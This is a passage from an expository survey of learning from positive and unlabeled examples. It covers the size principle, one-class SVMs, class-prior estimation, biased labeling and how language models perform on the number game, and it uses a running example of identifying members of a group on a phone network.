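Evidence from the "number game", in which people see up to four numbers and judge which others from 1 to 100 belong with them, is more mixed. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) found that people's answers fit the smallest matching rule better when they had seen more numbers. But *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared the same human data with several versions of the Bayesian model, and a version without the size principle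 fit about as well as the standard one. Its average divergence from people's answers was 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for the standard model and 0.30 for one with tuned parameters. A version that kept only the most probable hypothesis did much worse, at 0.60. These data support averaging over hypotheses more clearly than the size principle.

### One-class methods

Engineers face this problem in **one-class classification**, where they train a classifier only on members of the class. The standard methods draw a tight boundary around the examples in a space of measured features, rather than listing hypotheses such as "primes".

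The **one-class support vector machine** compares items using a kernel, a formula for similarity. The common Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical items and nearly 0 for very different ones. The method scores each item by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold ρ. In the geometry that the kernel defines, this is a flat boundary between the examples and the origin, and training pushes the boundary as far from the origin as possible. The origin stands in for the missing negatives, since an item unlike every example scores about zero. Formally, with φ(x) as the position of item x, the method minimizes

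½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w sets the direction of the boundary, and ξᵢ measures how far example i falls on the wrong side. The tightness parameter ν, between 0 and 1, is both the largest share of training examples that can fall outside the boundary and the smallest share that can fix its position. With ν = 0.05 and 200 known members, at most 10 fall outside and at least 10 fix the boundary's position.

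**Support vector data description** encloses the examples in a sphere with center c and radius R. It minimizes

R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

and ν again limits the share of examples outside. With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods produce the same boundary.

The sphere is closely related to the size principle. If members are spread evenly through a ball of unknown size, the smallest ball that contains all the examples has the highest likelihood. A learner that outputs this ball ignores all the larger ones, much as the closure does. After one example, the ball is a single point. A Bayesian learner would also average over larger balls, which gives it a margin that narrows as examples accumulate.

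Neither method has a setting that controls how many neighbors fall inside the boundary. Raising ν from 0.05 to 0.2 would let the boundary leave out up to 40 of the known members, starting with the least typical, but a relative whose calls look like those of a typical member would stay inside. The width of the kernel matters at least as much. A narrow kernel puts a small island around each example, and a wide one joins them into a single smooth region. Testing on held-out members can show that the islands are too small, but not that the region is too large.

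The deep versions replace the fixed kernel with a neural network. Deep SVDD minimizes the average squared distance from the network's outputs to a fixed center, plus a penalty on large weights. A "soft-boundary" variant keeps the radius R and the parameter ν. The basic version has neither, so the developer sets a distance threshold after training, perhaps one that accepts 95% of held-out members.

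Training a network this way can make the neighbor problem worse, because discarding whatever varies among the members brings them closer together, which lowers the loss. Suppose members differ from their relatives only in calling late at night, but some call at eleven and others at three. If the network discards the hour, it loses the only feature that distinguishes members from their relatives.

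### Distance in a learned feature space

Many systems avoid this by measuring distance in features that a network has already learned from other data. Word learning offers one test of whether those distances follow the intended distinction. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data from 520 people. Vera measured how far each test photograph was from the average of the teaching photographs in the feature spaces of eight trained image networks.

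Distance predicted part of people's behavior. People were less likely to extend a word to more distant items from the same broad category, such as animals, whichever of the eight networks was used to measure distance. But the same was true with a network with random weights, so the result is weak evidence about what training had added. In a later check that let the effect of distance vary from image to image, the effect remained clear for only five of the eight networks.

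The choice of examples affected how far people extended a word, and distance did not capture this effect. After three near-identical examples, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to 1.1% of the more remote items, such as other animals. After three varied examples, they extended it to 77.5%. In the main network Vera used, the average distance from the examples to those items barely differed between the two cases (0.89 and 0.85). No single distance threshold in any trained network reproduced the whole increase. The best threshold produced an increase of 67 percentage points, compared with 76 for people, a gap of about one photograph in this small exploratory comparison. An enclosing sphere would in principle do somewhat better than a fixed threshold, because varied examples give it a larger radius.

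Distance also fails when a concept's members form separate clusters. Vera taught invented words to a program that represents each word by the average of five example images. It named new images correctly 94% of the time when each word meant one kind of thing. When each word covered two very different kinds, such as frogs and trucks, accuracy dropped to 53%, where guessing would score 33%. The average of a frog and a truck is a point that resembles neither. A phone group made up of organizers and drivers could cause the same difficulty, and a sphere large enough for both would also contain whoever lies between them. (A later section considers whether distance explains how far the effects of fine-tuning spread in language models.)

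### Language models

A language model can learn a concept from examples in its prompt, but the developer then has no ν or radius to set. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the number game and a similar game with cities to test whether five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, narrow the concept as examples accumulate. With only the basic instructions, the models narrowed it little and often accepted far too much. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers it was asked about, while people accepted 24%. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, GPT-4o did not clearly favor "numbers ending in 3" over "odd numbers", although the size principle favors the narrower rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1.

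GPT-4o identified the properties of individual numbers almost perfectly when asked directly, so a lack of arithmetic knowledge did not keep it from narrowing its answers. When the prompt listed those properties for each number, its answers narrowed about as much as people's did. A developer who wants a narrow reading of a few examples may get that reading by stating what the examples have in common.

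Bazigaran and Sohn found the opposite error in o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. After one example, o1-mini accepted almost nothing except the number it had seen, whereas people already generalized. By four examples, it matched the Bayesian model about as closely as people did. The version of the Bayesian model that best matched o1-mini ignores priors and picks the smallest set containing the examples, which after one example is that number alone. Removing the size principle from the model made the match worse.

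More recent models can also settle on a broad rule too quickly. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 psychology experiments, including the number game. In one trial, the examples were 15, 39 and 35, and only 2 of 11 people thought that 41 belonged. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. But the range from 15 to 39 contains only 25 numbers, so after three examples the size principle favors it over the 50 odd numbers by 8 to 1. A model that used the size principle would need a prior of more than 8 to 1 for "odd numbers" to prefer that rule. Wu and colleagues chose this trial because the models disagreed with people, so it does not show how often such errors occur. The study covers no model released after April 2026.

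## What do unlabeled examples add?

One-class methods use only the known members, so they can measure how common a feature is among members but not how common it is in the population. Suppose the 200 known members on the phone network are a fifth of all members, and 10 of them share one calling pattern while another 10 share a second. A one-class method treats the two patterns alike, since about 50 members in total follow each. But if 50 users on the whole network follow the first pattern and 500 follow the second, the first is much stronger evidence of membership, because everyone who follows it is a member, compared with only one in ten of those who follow the second.

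Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, argue that adding an unlabeled sample of users turns the task into ordinary two-class classification. The learner can then look for regions where labeled examples are common relative to the population of users, instead of regions where they are dense.

### Accepting as few unlabeled items as possible

The simplest way to use an unlabeled sample is to count how many of its items each hypothesis accepts. In *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2002) proposed that the learner keep only the hypotheses that accept every positive example, then pick the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled items. On the phone network, boundaries around the members, the members and neighbors, and everybody all accept the 200 known members. In a random sample of 1,000 users, these boundaries accept about 10, 30 and 1,000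 people, so the learner picks the boundary around the members.

To see why the count is the right measure, let A be the share of the population that a hypothesis accepts, m the share of members it misses, and π the class prior. The accepted members make up π(1 − m) of the population, so the wrongly accepted non-members make up A − π + πm. Adding the missed members, πm, gives

error = A − π + 2πm.

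The classifier in the running example accepts 2% of users and misses 20% of members, who make up 1% of users. Its error is 2% − 1% + 0.4% = 1.4%, which matches its accuracy of 98.6%. The class prior π is the same for every hypothesis, so among hypotheses that miss almost no members, the one that accepts the smallest share of users, A, has the smallest error. The learner can therefore choose that hypothesis without knowing π.

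This rule also solves the half-plane problem, because the outsider on the circle is as easy to spot in the unlabeled sample as in the reference sample described earlier. With unlabeled data from the true population, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable without the smoothness assumption.

The guarantee requires the positives to be a random sample of members and the target concept to be in the hypothesis class. The class must also be limited. If it includes a boundary around only the 200 known members, the learner will choose that boundary because it accepts only about 2 users in 1,000. For cases where no hypothesis is perfect, Liu and colleagues let the user set a target recall and then minimize the number of unlabeled examples accepted. They acknowledge that this minimization is hard and that users have no easy way to choose the target recall. Their text classifier instead used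 a heuristic to pick out the documents most likely to be negative and trained on those.

### Correcting scores for missing labels

Another approach is to train an ordinary classifier to predict which items carry a label. Its scores are too low as estimates of membership, because most members have no label. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that one division corrects them if the labels are **selected completely at random** (SCAR). Under SCAR, every member has the same chance c of carrying a label, whatever its features, and c is the label frequency. (A later section covers what happens when some kinds of members are easier to find than others.)

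The derivation takes two steps. Only members carry labels, so an item with features x carries one with probability P(labeled | member, x) · P(member | x). Under SCAR the first factor is c for every x, so

P(labeled | x) = c · P(member | x).

Suppose 100 phone users share a calling pattern and 60 of them are members. With c = 0.2, about 12 of the 100 are labeled, so a well-trained classifier gives users with this pattern a score of 0.12. Dividing that score by 0.2 gives 0.6, the correct probability of membership.

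An investigator can rank users without knowing c, because dividing every score by a constant doesn't change their order. But deciding whether to accept each user requires c. To accept users who are more likely than not to be members, the investigator should set the threshold at 0.1 instead of 0.5. At 0.5 the classifier would accept nobody, because no correct score can exceed c.

The same formula can supply weights for a second round of training. Of the 88 unlabeled users with this pattern, 48 are members, so each of the 88 appears in the training data twice, once as a member with weight 0.55 and once as a non-member with weight 0.45.

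To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's scores over labeled members that it did not train on. In a simulation with a true c of 0.2, averaging over 20 such members gave an estimate of 0.193. The method works if every labeled member has features that only members have, because P(member | x) is then 1 and the score equals c. If non-members share those features, the estimate is too low. For example, if all the known members had patterns like the one above, the average score would be 0.12. The correction would then turn 0.12 into 1, so all 100 users would be rated as certain members, including the 40 who are not members.

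Elkan and Noto tested the correction on a database of transport proteins, which carry substances across cell membranes. They used 2,453 records from this database as positives and 4,906 records from a general protein database as unlabeled items. Earlier manual checks had found 348 transport proteins among the unlabeled records, so the results could be scored. The weighted version classified 95.7% of records correctly, compared with 96.0% for a classifier trained on the true labels. But this test was much easier than a search for a rare group, because transport proteins made up 38% of all the records and 88% of them were labeled.

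### Estimating the missing errors

A neural network learns by reducing an estimate of its average loss, or **risk**. The risk of a classifier g has one part for members and one for non-members:

R(g) = π · R₊(g) + (1 − π) · R₋(g).

If every mistake costs 1, R₊ is the share of members that g misses and R₋ is the false positive rate. Calculating R₋ directly takes labeled non-members. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, explain how earlier work replaced it. Treat everyone in the population as a non-member, add up the loss, and subtract the part that comes from members:

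(1 − π) · R₋(g) = U(g) − π · P(g).

U is the average loss on unlabeled items and P is the average loss on labeled members, both calculated as if every item were a non-member. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, U is the share of the population that g accepts and P is its recall. For the phone classifier, the formula gives 2% − 1% × 80% = 1.2% of the population, or the 1,200 wrongly accepted neighbors. An investigator who knew the class prior could therefore calculate how many accepted users do not belong without identifying any of them.

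Substituting this expression into the risk gives

R(g) = π · R₊(g) + U(g) − π · P(g).

This estimator is **unbiased**: for any classifier fixed in advance, its average over random samples equals the true risk.

A flexible network is not fixed in advance, so training can use the subtracted term to push the estimated risk below zero. Suppose the network memorizes the 200 known members and rejects everyone else. It misses none of the labeled members, so R₊ = 0 and P = 1, and it accepts 0.2% of all users. The estimated risk is 0 + 0.2% − 1% = −0.8%, but the true error is 0.8% because the network misses the other 800 members. A perfect classifier would have an estimated risk of zero, so training favors memorization. If the loss has no upper limit, as with the logistic loss, training can lower the estimate indefinitely by making the network more confident about the known members.

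The difference U − πP stands for the loss on non-members, which cannot be negative. Kiryo and colleagues therefore replaced it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

R̃(g) = π · R₊(g) + max{0, U(g) − π · P(g)}.

Training uses small batches of data, and when the difference is negative for a batch, the algorithm adjusts the network to raise it, which undoes some of the memorization. The memorizing network now has an estimated risk of zero, the same as a perfect classifier, so the correction removes the reward for memorizing but does not by itself identify the better boundary.

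In experiments on four datasets of images, text and numerical data, networks trained with 1,000 labeled positives overfitted badly with the unbiased estimator but not with the non-negative one. On three of the datasets, the non-negative estimator also outperformed ordinary training with the same positives and roughly 250 to 560 labeled negatives. Members of the concept made up 40% to 50% of each dataset.

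The choice of loss function can also produce a boundary that accepts everything. Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, trained classifiers to separate handwritten zeros from each of the other nine digits. When zeros made up 90% of the population, classifiers trained with the common hinge loss accepted essentially every image, so their error was about 10% for every digit. Classifiers trained with the ramp loss had errors between 1.4% and 8.9%. Training treats the members in the unlabeled sample as non-members, which adds a penalty for confident scores under the hinge loss. With the ramp loss, the losses for calling an item a member and a non-member always add up to 1, so the extra penalty is a constant and has no effect.

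### What a wrong class prior does

The investigator has to supply a value for π to use the risk estimators. With an estimate π̂, training in effect minimizes A + 2π̂m, where A is the accepted share and 2π̂m is a penalty for missed members. The result depends on whether the measured features can distinguish members from neighbors.

Suppose they cannot, so that any boundary accepts all 3,000 similar callers or none. Accepting all of them gives a total of 3%, and accepting none gives 2π̂. With the true prior of 1%, the learner rejects them all, which is better because it makes 1,000 mistakes instead of 2,000. If π̂ is above 1.5%, the learner accepts all 3,000, and two thirds of its list are neighbors.

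If the features do separate the two groups, a boundary around the members alone gives a total of 1%. The learner prefers this boundary for any π̂ above 0.5%, so even a large overestimate does no harm. Below 0.5% it accepts nobody. Du Plessis and colleagues prove that, in general, the method fails when the estimate is half the true prior or less. They add that the estimate must be accurate for rare classes but can be rough when members are the large majority.

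Kiryo and colleagues tested smaller errors by giving their method priors between 80% and 120% of the true value. Underestimates reduced performance more than overestimates did, and a prior 10% or 20% too high gave the best results on three of the four data sets. They suggest that a higher prior makes the non-negative correction more active, which reduces overfitting. This benefit is a side effect of how the networks train, so it isn't a reason to overestimate how common a rare group is.

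### Why the data do not determine the class prior

On the phone network, 200 of 100,000 users are labeled, so the class prior times the label frequency is 0.2%. The group could have 1,000 members with 20% of them labeled, or 500 members with 40% labeled. If it has 500, the other 500 of the 1,000 would be outsiders whose calling habits have exactly the same distribution as the members'. The labeled members and the network as a whole would look the same in both cases.

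*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives the general argument. Let f₊ and f₋ be the distributions of members' and non-members' features. The population's distribution is

f = πf₊ + (1 − π)f₋.

For any number k between 0 and 1, the same f also results from a smaller prior kπ, if the non-members have the distribution

f₋′ = [(1 − k)πf₊ + (1 − π)f₋] / (1 − kπ).

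This moves a share 1 − k of the members into the other class. The learner has samples only from f and f₊, so it cannot tell whether this has happened, even with unlimited data.

The data put an upper limit on the class prior π, the share of all users who are members. Suppose 30% of the known members follow a certain calling pattern, but only 0.3% of all users do. Members with that pattern make up 30% × π of the population, which cannot exceed 0.3%, so π is at most 1%. Each calling pattern gives a limit in this way, and with enough data, the lowest of these limits is the largest π that fits.

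Researchers usually get a single answer by assuming that the true prior equals this largest value. The formal condition is **irreducibility**, which *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) credits to Blanchard and colleagues. It requires that f₋ is not a mixture containing f₊, so no part of the non-members may have the same distribution as the members. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes this as choosing the prior that makes the two classes as different as possible.

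A stronger assumption than irreducibility is that some region contains only members. Such a region gives the class prior directly, as the calling pattern above would if everyone who followed it were a member. Irreducibility can hold without such a region. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the members' curve is at least as wide as the other. Both classes occur everywhere, but the ratio of non-members to members approaches zero far out on the members' side. An estimate then depends on regions with few examples of either class. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that even under irreducibility, every estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

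Elkan and Noto write that the prior π can be estimated when the labeled and unlabeled items come from one sample, but not when they are collected separately. One sample gives the product of π and c, but separating them still requires an assumption. Their estimate of c assumes that labeled members have features that no outsider has.

Neighbors are the people most likely to make these assumptions fail. If the 2,000 relatives and drivers have the same distribution of measured features as the members, the largest prior that fits the data is 3%, and an investigator who assumes irreducibility will conclude that the group has 3,000 members. A learner that uses this estimate accepts all 3,000 similar callers. The formula for wrongly accepted users then gives 3% − 3% × 100% = 0, although 2,000 of the accepted callers are not members. A larger sample would make the investigator more confident in the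 3% estimate without correcting it.

### Sample sizes and the cost of an unknown prior

When the hypothesis class contains a perfect boundary, Liu and colleagues' counting rule succeeds with roughly

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

positive examples and the same number of unlabeled ones, where d is the VC dimension, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that this is nearly the best possible for the positives. Any learner needs about (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε of them in the worst case, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

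The number of unlabeled items a learner needs depends on a different property of the class, which Mansouri and Ben-David call the **claw number**. It is the largest h such that, for every m ≥ h, there is a set of m points from which the class can leave out any h points and accept the rest. Half-planes have claw number 1. Given a set of points on a circle, a half-plane can leave out any one of them but not every pair, because cutting off two points on opposite sides also cuts off points between them. Rectangles have claw number 0, because no rectangle can leave out a point in the middle of a set while accepting the points around it.

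In the worst case, a class with a claw number of at least 1 needs about (h + ln(1/δ)) / ε unlabeled items, however many positives the learner has. In the circle example, if an outsider's point holds 5% of the population, the positives don't reveal it, so the learner has to find it in the unlabeled sample. The learner needs 59 random items for a 95% chance of drawing that point at least once. If the claw number is 0, positives alone are enough, which agrees with the earlier theorem about intersections. The claw number never exceeds the VC dimension and can be much smaller, so for some classes the number of unlabeled items proved necessary is lower than the number proved sufficient.

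If no hypothesis is perfect but the learner knows the class prior, the required numbers of positive and unlabeled examples each grow with d/ε² instead of d/ε. To get within 5 percentage points of the best hypothesis's error (ε = 0.05), the learner needs about 20 times as many of each.

If no hypothesis is perfect and the prior is unknown, more data may not help at all. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no learner can guarantee an error below

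max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

times the error of the best hypothesis. At a class prior of 1%, this factor is 99. Their proof uses a population in which all items look identical. In one version 1% of them are members, and in the other 99% are. The labeled and unlabeled samples are the same in both versions, so the learner cannot tell whether to accept the items or reject them. The best choice has an error of 1% and the wrong choice has an error of 99%.

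They also prove that a learner can come arbitrarily close to this factor by minimizing the share of examples it accepts plus the share of positives it misses. That guarantee is almost useless on the phone network. Accepting nobody gives an error of 1%, and the guarantee beats that only if the best boundary misclassifies about 10 or fewer of the 100,000 users.

An investigator usually knows at least that members are a minority, which rules out the population in the proof. But if the 3,000 similar callers look identical, they might still include 1,000 members or 2,500. It is better to reject them all in the first case and accept them all in the second, but the data are the same in both. A rough estimate of the prior helps considerably. By Mansouri and Ben-David's results, estimating the prior at 2% when it is actually 1% reduces the factor from 99 to 3, and using the exact value reduces it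 to 1, apart from sampling error.

A known prior also gives a simple limit on boundary spread. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, use the fact that the number of wrongly accepted items minus the number of missed members equals the number of accepted items minus the number of members. If the investigator knows that the group has 1,000 members and accepts exactly 1,000 users, every wrongly accepted user corresponds to one missed member. Accepting 90% of held-out known members would then imply about 100 missed members and 100 wrongly accepted users. (Their paper applies this to learners that choose which items to have labeled, which a later section discusses.)

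### Current methods

Recent work tries to make the risk estimators more stable. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the cutoff at zero with a more stable alternative, designed to tolerate moderate errors in the class prior. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative estimator to populations where, as on the phone network, members are rare and some undiscovered ones are hard to separate from non-members.

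Other methods train without a class prior. In *Angular Regularization for Positive-Unlabeled Learning on the Hypersphere*, Sevetlidis, Pavlidis and Gasteratos (2025) map every item to a point on a sphere. Training pulls labeled members toward a single direction, the prototype, and pushes unlabeled items away from one another so that they don't all gather near the prototype. They report results that match or beat those of earlier methods on three image collections and one medical dataset.

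The class prior, π, matters again when the developer sets the threshold for acceptance, because the best threshold depends on it in Sevetlidis and colleagues' analysis. The analysis also assumes that non-members are spread evenly over the sphere, or at least have no preferred direction. Neighbors are likely to cluster near the prototype, which would violate this assumption.

*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* presents PUICL, a model that doesn't need to be trained on each new data set. PUICL is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 1.23 million parameters. It was trained on artificial data sets, where its answers could be checked against the true labels. For a new task, it reads the labeled positives and the unlabeled items together and estimates the probability that each unlabeled item is positive, all in one pass.

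Similar models for ordinary classification fill in a missing label with the average of the known labels. When only positives are labeled, that average would mark every unlabeled item as a member. PUICL instead uses a separate learned code for "unlabeled". It also lets unlabeled items influence one another's predictions, because their overall distribution is part of the evidence.

The comparison covered 20 tasks made from standard data sets, and the table gives the average AUC and F₁. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

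| Method | AUC | Accuracy | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUICL | 0.882 | 0.802 | 0.758 |
| uLSIF, which compares the densities of the two samples | 0.841 | not reported | not reported |
| (TED)ⁿ, which alternates between estimating the prior and training | 0.832 | 0.786 | 0.759 |
| EMPU, a statistical model of the density ratio | 0.824 | 0.736 | 0.708 |
| VPU, which needs no class prior | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.517 |

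PUICL had the best average AUC and accuracy, and nearly tied with (TED)ⁿ on F₁. But about half of the unlabeled items in these tasks were members, and the labeled positives were a random sample. PUICL's training data also satisfied SCAR and had at most 20 features, and members made up at least 10% of its unlabeled items. PUICL gives no estimate of the class prior.

An AUC of 0.882 would be of limited use for finding a rare group. At that AUC, about 11,700 non-members on the phone network would score higher than the average member.

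## What if the known positives are not typical?

Most of the methods in the last section assume that the known members are a random sample of all members, but usually they are the ones that were easiest to find. A medical record contains a diagnosis only if the patient saw a doctor. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) note in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that whether a patient sees a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are and on the patient's socio-economic status. Databases built from web pages contain more facts about top sports teams than about minor ones.

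The **propensity score** e(x) is the probability that a member with features x carries a label. Under SCAR it is the same for every member. Bekker and colleagues call labels **selected at random** (SAR) if the score varies but depends only on the measured features. Despite the name, such labels are not a random sample of members. An item with features x then carries a label with probability

P(labeled | x) = e(x) · P(member | x).

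### Two errors from one biased sample

Suppose police found all 200 known members at checkpoints on one road. Of the group's 1,000 members, 400 drive that road regularly, and their phone records show it. The other 600 work in town, have a different calling pattern, and have never been noticed.

If no outsider shares the drivers' pattern, half of the users with that pattern are labeled. Elkan and Noto's method therefore estimates a label frequency of 0.5, although the true figure is 0.2, and the investigator concludes that the group has 400 members. The classifier accepts the drivers and rejects everyone in town.

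Now suppose 600 of the group's neighbors are delivery drivers with the same pattern. Only 200 of the 1,000 users with that pattern are labeled, so the estimate drops to 0.2 and the classifier accepts all 1,000. The boundary is then too tight around the town members and too loose around the drivers.

| | No outsider drives the road | 600 outsiders drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated label frequency | 50% | 20% |
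| Inferred size of the group | 400 | 1,000 |
| Recall on held-out known members | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 40% | 40% |
| True precision | 100% | 40% |

The second case is harder to notice, because the inferred size happens to be correct. The classifier misses 600 members and wrongly accepts 600 outsiders, so it accepts 1,000 users, which is the group's true size. An investigator who knew that size, and saw the classifier accept every held-out known member, would conclude that it had made no mistakes.

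Bekker and colleagues saw a similar effect in experiments with biased labels. Treating every unlabeled item as a non-member sometimes worked better than methods that assume SCAR. They explain that a SCAR method is designed to accept the right proportion of items, so if it picks the wrong region, it both accepts non-members and misses members. The simpler method accepts fewer items, so most of its errors are missed members.

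### How many more examples a biased sample needs

Mansouri and Ben-David measure this bias with a **weight ratio**, r. Each region where two hypotheses in the class can disagree contains some share of the labeled positives and some share of all members. The weight ratio is the smallest value, across these regions, of the first share divided by the second. In the road example, the town members make up 60% of the group and none of the labels, so r is 0 if the hypothesis class can separate them from the drivers. In that case, no number of labels from the checkpoints would be enough.

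Suppose instead that police find 180 drivers and 20 town members. The town members are now 10% of the labels, so r = 10/60, or one sixth. If the hypothesis class contains a perfect boundary, the rule of accepting every known member and as few unlabeled items as possible still works. The learner doesn't need the propensity scores or the class prior, only a labeled example from each region that a bad boundary would leave out. With r at one sixth, a region with 5% of the members may supply as little as 0.83% of the labels. In that case, the learner needs about 358 labels for a 95% chance of getting at least one example from the region, compared with 59 from a random sample.

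A harder case is **positive covariate shift**, in which the positives come from a population with a different mix of features, but features relate to membership in the same way. For example, the known members might come from a foreign phone network, where some have calling patterns that nobody at home has. The correct boundary at home need not include those patterns, so forcing it to do so could distort it.

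The table gives Mansouri and Ben-David's sufficient sample sizes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. As before, d is the VC dimension and ε is the tolerated error. In the last row, k is the number of features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and γ is a margin separating members from non-members. The learner in that row also needs a lower limit π₀ on the class prior.

| How the positives arise | Positive examples | Unlabeled examples |
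|---|---|---|
| Random sample of members (SCAR) | d / ε | d / ε |
| Some members are easier to find (SAR) | d / (rε) | d / ε |
| Positive covariate shift | d / (r²ε) | (√k/γ)^k / (π₀ε) + d / ε |

When r is one sixth, SAR requires 6 times as many positives and covariate shift requires 36 times as many. The large unlabeled sample in the last row is used to identify the irrelevant positives. The algorithm divides the feature space into small boxes and discards any positive whose box contains no unlabeled item. With γ = 0.1, there are about 200 boxes for two features and 10^15 for ten. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that in the worst case the total sample must grow exponentially with the number of features, though their lower bound is much smaller than the number of boxes.

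### When the members themselves change

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) allows the members to change completely, provided the non-members stay the same. One of its examples is spam, which changes quickly as spammers adapt, while ordinary email changes slowly. The learner is given labeled spam and unlabeled email from an earlier period, plus unlabeled email from the current one.

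The learner first uses the earlier data to estimate how likely each old email is to be ordinary. It then weights the old emails by these probabilities to get a sample that stands in for ordinary email. Finally, it compares this sample with the current emails, and whatever the sample does not account for is probably spam. This can work even if the new spam has nothing in common with the old.

The method treats the proportion of spam in each period as known, and it requires the labeled spam to be typical of spam in the earlier period. It would not help with the checkpoint labels, because the 600 town members would look like ordinary users in the first step and the learner would put them in its sample of non-members.

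### Weighting members by how hard they are to find

An investigator who knows the propensity scores can weight the known members to account for those not yet found. A labeled member with propensity e represents 1/e members on average. With 180 drivers and 20 town members labeled, the propensity is 180/400 = 0.45 for drivers and 20/600 = 1/30 for town members. The drivers then count as 180/0.45 = 400 members and the town members as 20 × 30 = 600, which gives the correct total of 1,000. Even if no outsiders shared either pattern, Elkan and Noto's method would produce an estimate of only about 490 members and give each unlabeled town member an 8% chance of belonging.

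Bekker and colleagues turn this into a training method. Every unlabeled item counts as one non-member. Every labeled item counts as 1/e members and 1 − 1/e non-members, a negative number that cancels out the undiscovered members among the unlabeled items. Let ℓ₁ be the loss if an item is a member and ℓ₀ the loss if it is not. A member's average contribution is then

e · [(1/e)ℓ₁ + (1 − 1/e)ℓ₀] + (1 − e)ℓ₀ = ℓ₁,

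the same as if every member carried a label.

The weights also magnify the effects of chance and error. Each known town member counts 30 times, so if police happened to find five more, the estimated size of the group would rise by 150. If the investigator believed their propensity was 1/60, the 20 labels would represent 1,200 town members instead of 600, and if the investigator believed it was 1/15, they would represent 300. Bekker and colleagues expect underestimated propensities to produce more bias than overestimated ones, because the classifier then treats membership as more common than it is.

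Reweighting the labeled examples cannot account for a kind of member that never appears among them. Methods for biased labels assume that nearly every member has some chance of being labeled, as *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) explains. Changing the loss function does not help either, because the bias comes from how the positives were sampled, as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* shows.

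Occasionally the propensities can be worked out from how the data were collected. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results. The propensity is then the chance that a patient is tested, multiplied by the chance that a positive result is recorded.

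### Why membership and propensity are hard to separate

Usually the investigator has to estimate the propensities from the same data, which show only the product e(x) · P(member | x). In the last section's example, 12 of the 100 users with one calling pattern were labeled and 60 were members. But the same 12 labels would fit if all 100 were members who are hard to find, or if the 12 were the only members. SCAR assumes that every pattern has the same propensity. If each pattern can have its own, the investigator cannot distinguish these cases even with unlimited data.

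One remedy is to assume a mathematical form. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, assume that membership and propensity each follow a logistic curve, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They prove that the product of the two determines both curves, but not which is which. On the phone network, the same labels would be predicted if night callers tend to be members and drivers are easy to find, or if drivers tend to be members and night callers are easy to find. To choose between these solutions, the researchers assume that the features have larger weights in the membership curve.

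Another remedy is to specify which features affect discovery. If the propensity depends only on a user's region, the investigator can divide the users by region and apply a SCAR method within each, making the method's usual assumption to estimate the class prior. Bekker and colleagues also propose a method that avoids this division by alternating between estimating membership and estimating propensity. It ranked significantly better than two SCAR methods on eight data sets, but they gave it the features that determined the labeling.

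*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (Weng and Engelhard, 2026) shows how much this information matters. Weng and Engelhard simulated 4,000 patients with four features. Two affected who would develop a condition, and the other two affected how soon a doctor would diagnose it. Half of the patients had the condition, and half of those were diagnosed before the data ended. A classifier trained on every patient's true status reached an AUC of 0.90, and a SCAR method reached 0.83. A joint model of membership and propensity also reached 0.90 when its propensity part could use only the two features that affected diagnosis timing. When that part could use all four, the model's average AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing, because the propensity part had absorbed the information about who had the condition.

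The unrestricted model reached 0.90 in one of the other simulations. But when the timing of diagnosis was unrelated to the features, so that SCAR held, it scored 0.24, compared with 0.90 for the SCAR method. *PUe* (2026) describes another failure, in which the estimated propensities approach 1 for labeled items and 0 for unlabeled ones, so each known member represents almost nobody else.

Dates of diagnosis can substitute for knowing the right features. In the main simulation, a model that used the dates reached 0.89 with all four features available. Weng and Engelhard also studied the records of 33,137 children, 1.28% of whom had an autism diagnosis. Each record was a list of 256 numbers plus demographic data, so nobody could say which features affected the timing of a diagnosis. A neural network that used the dates performed best on these records.

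### Comparing groups without knowing their true rates

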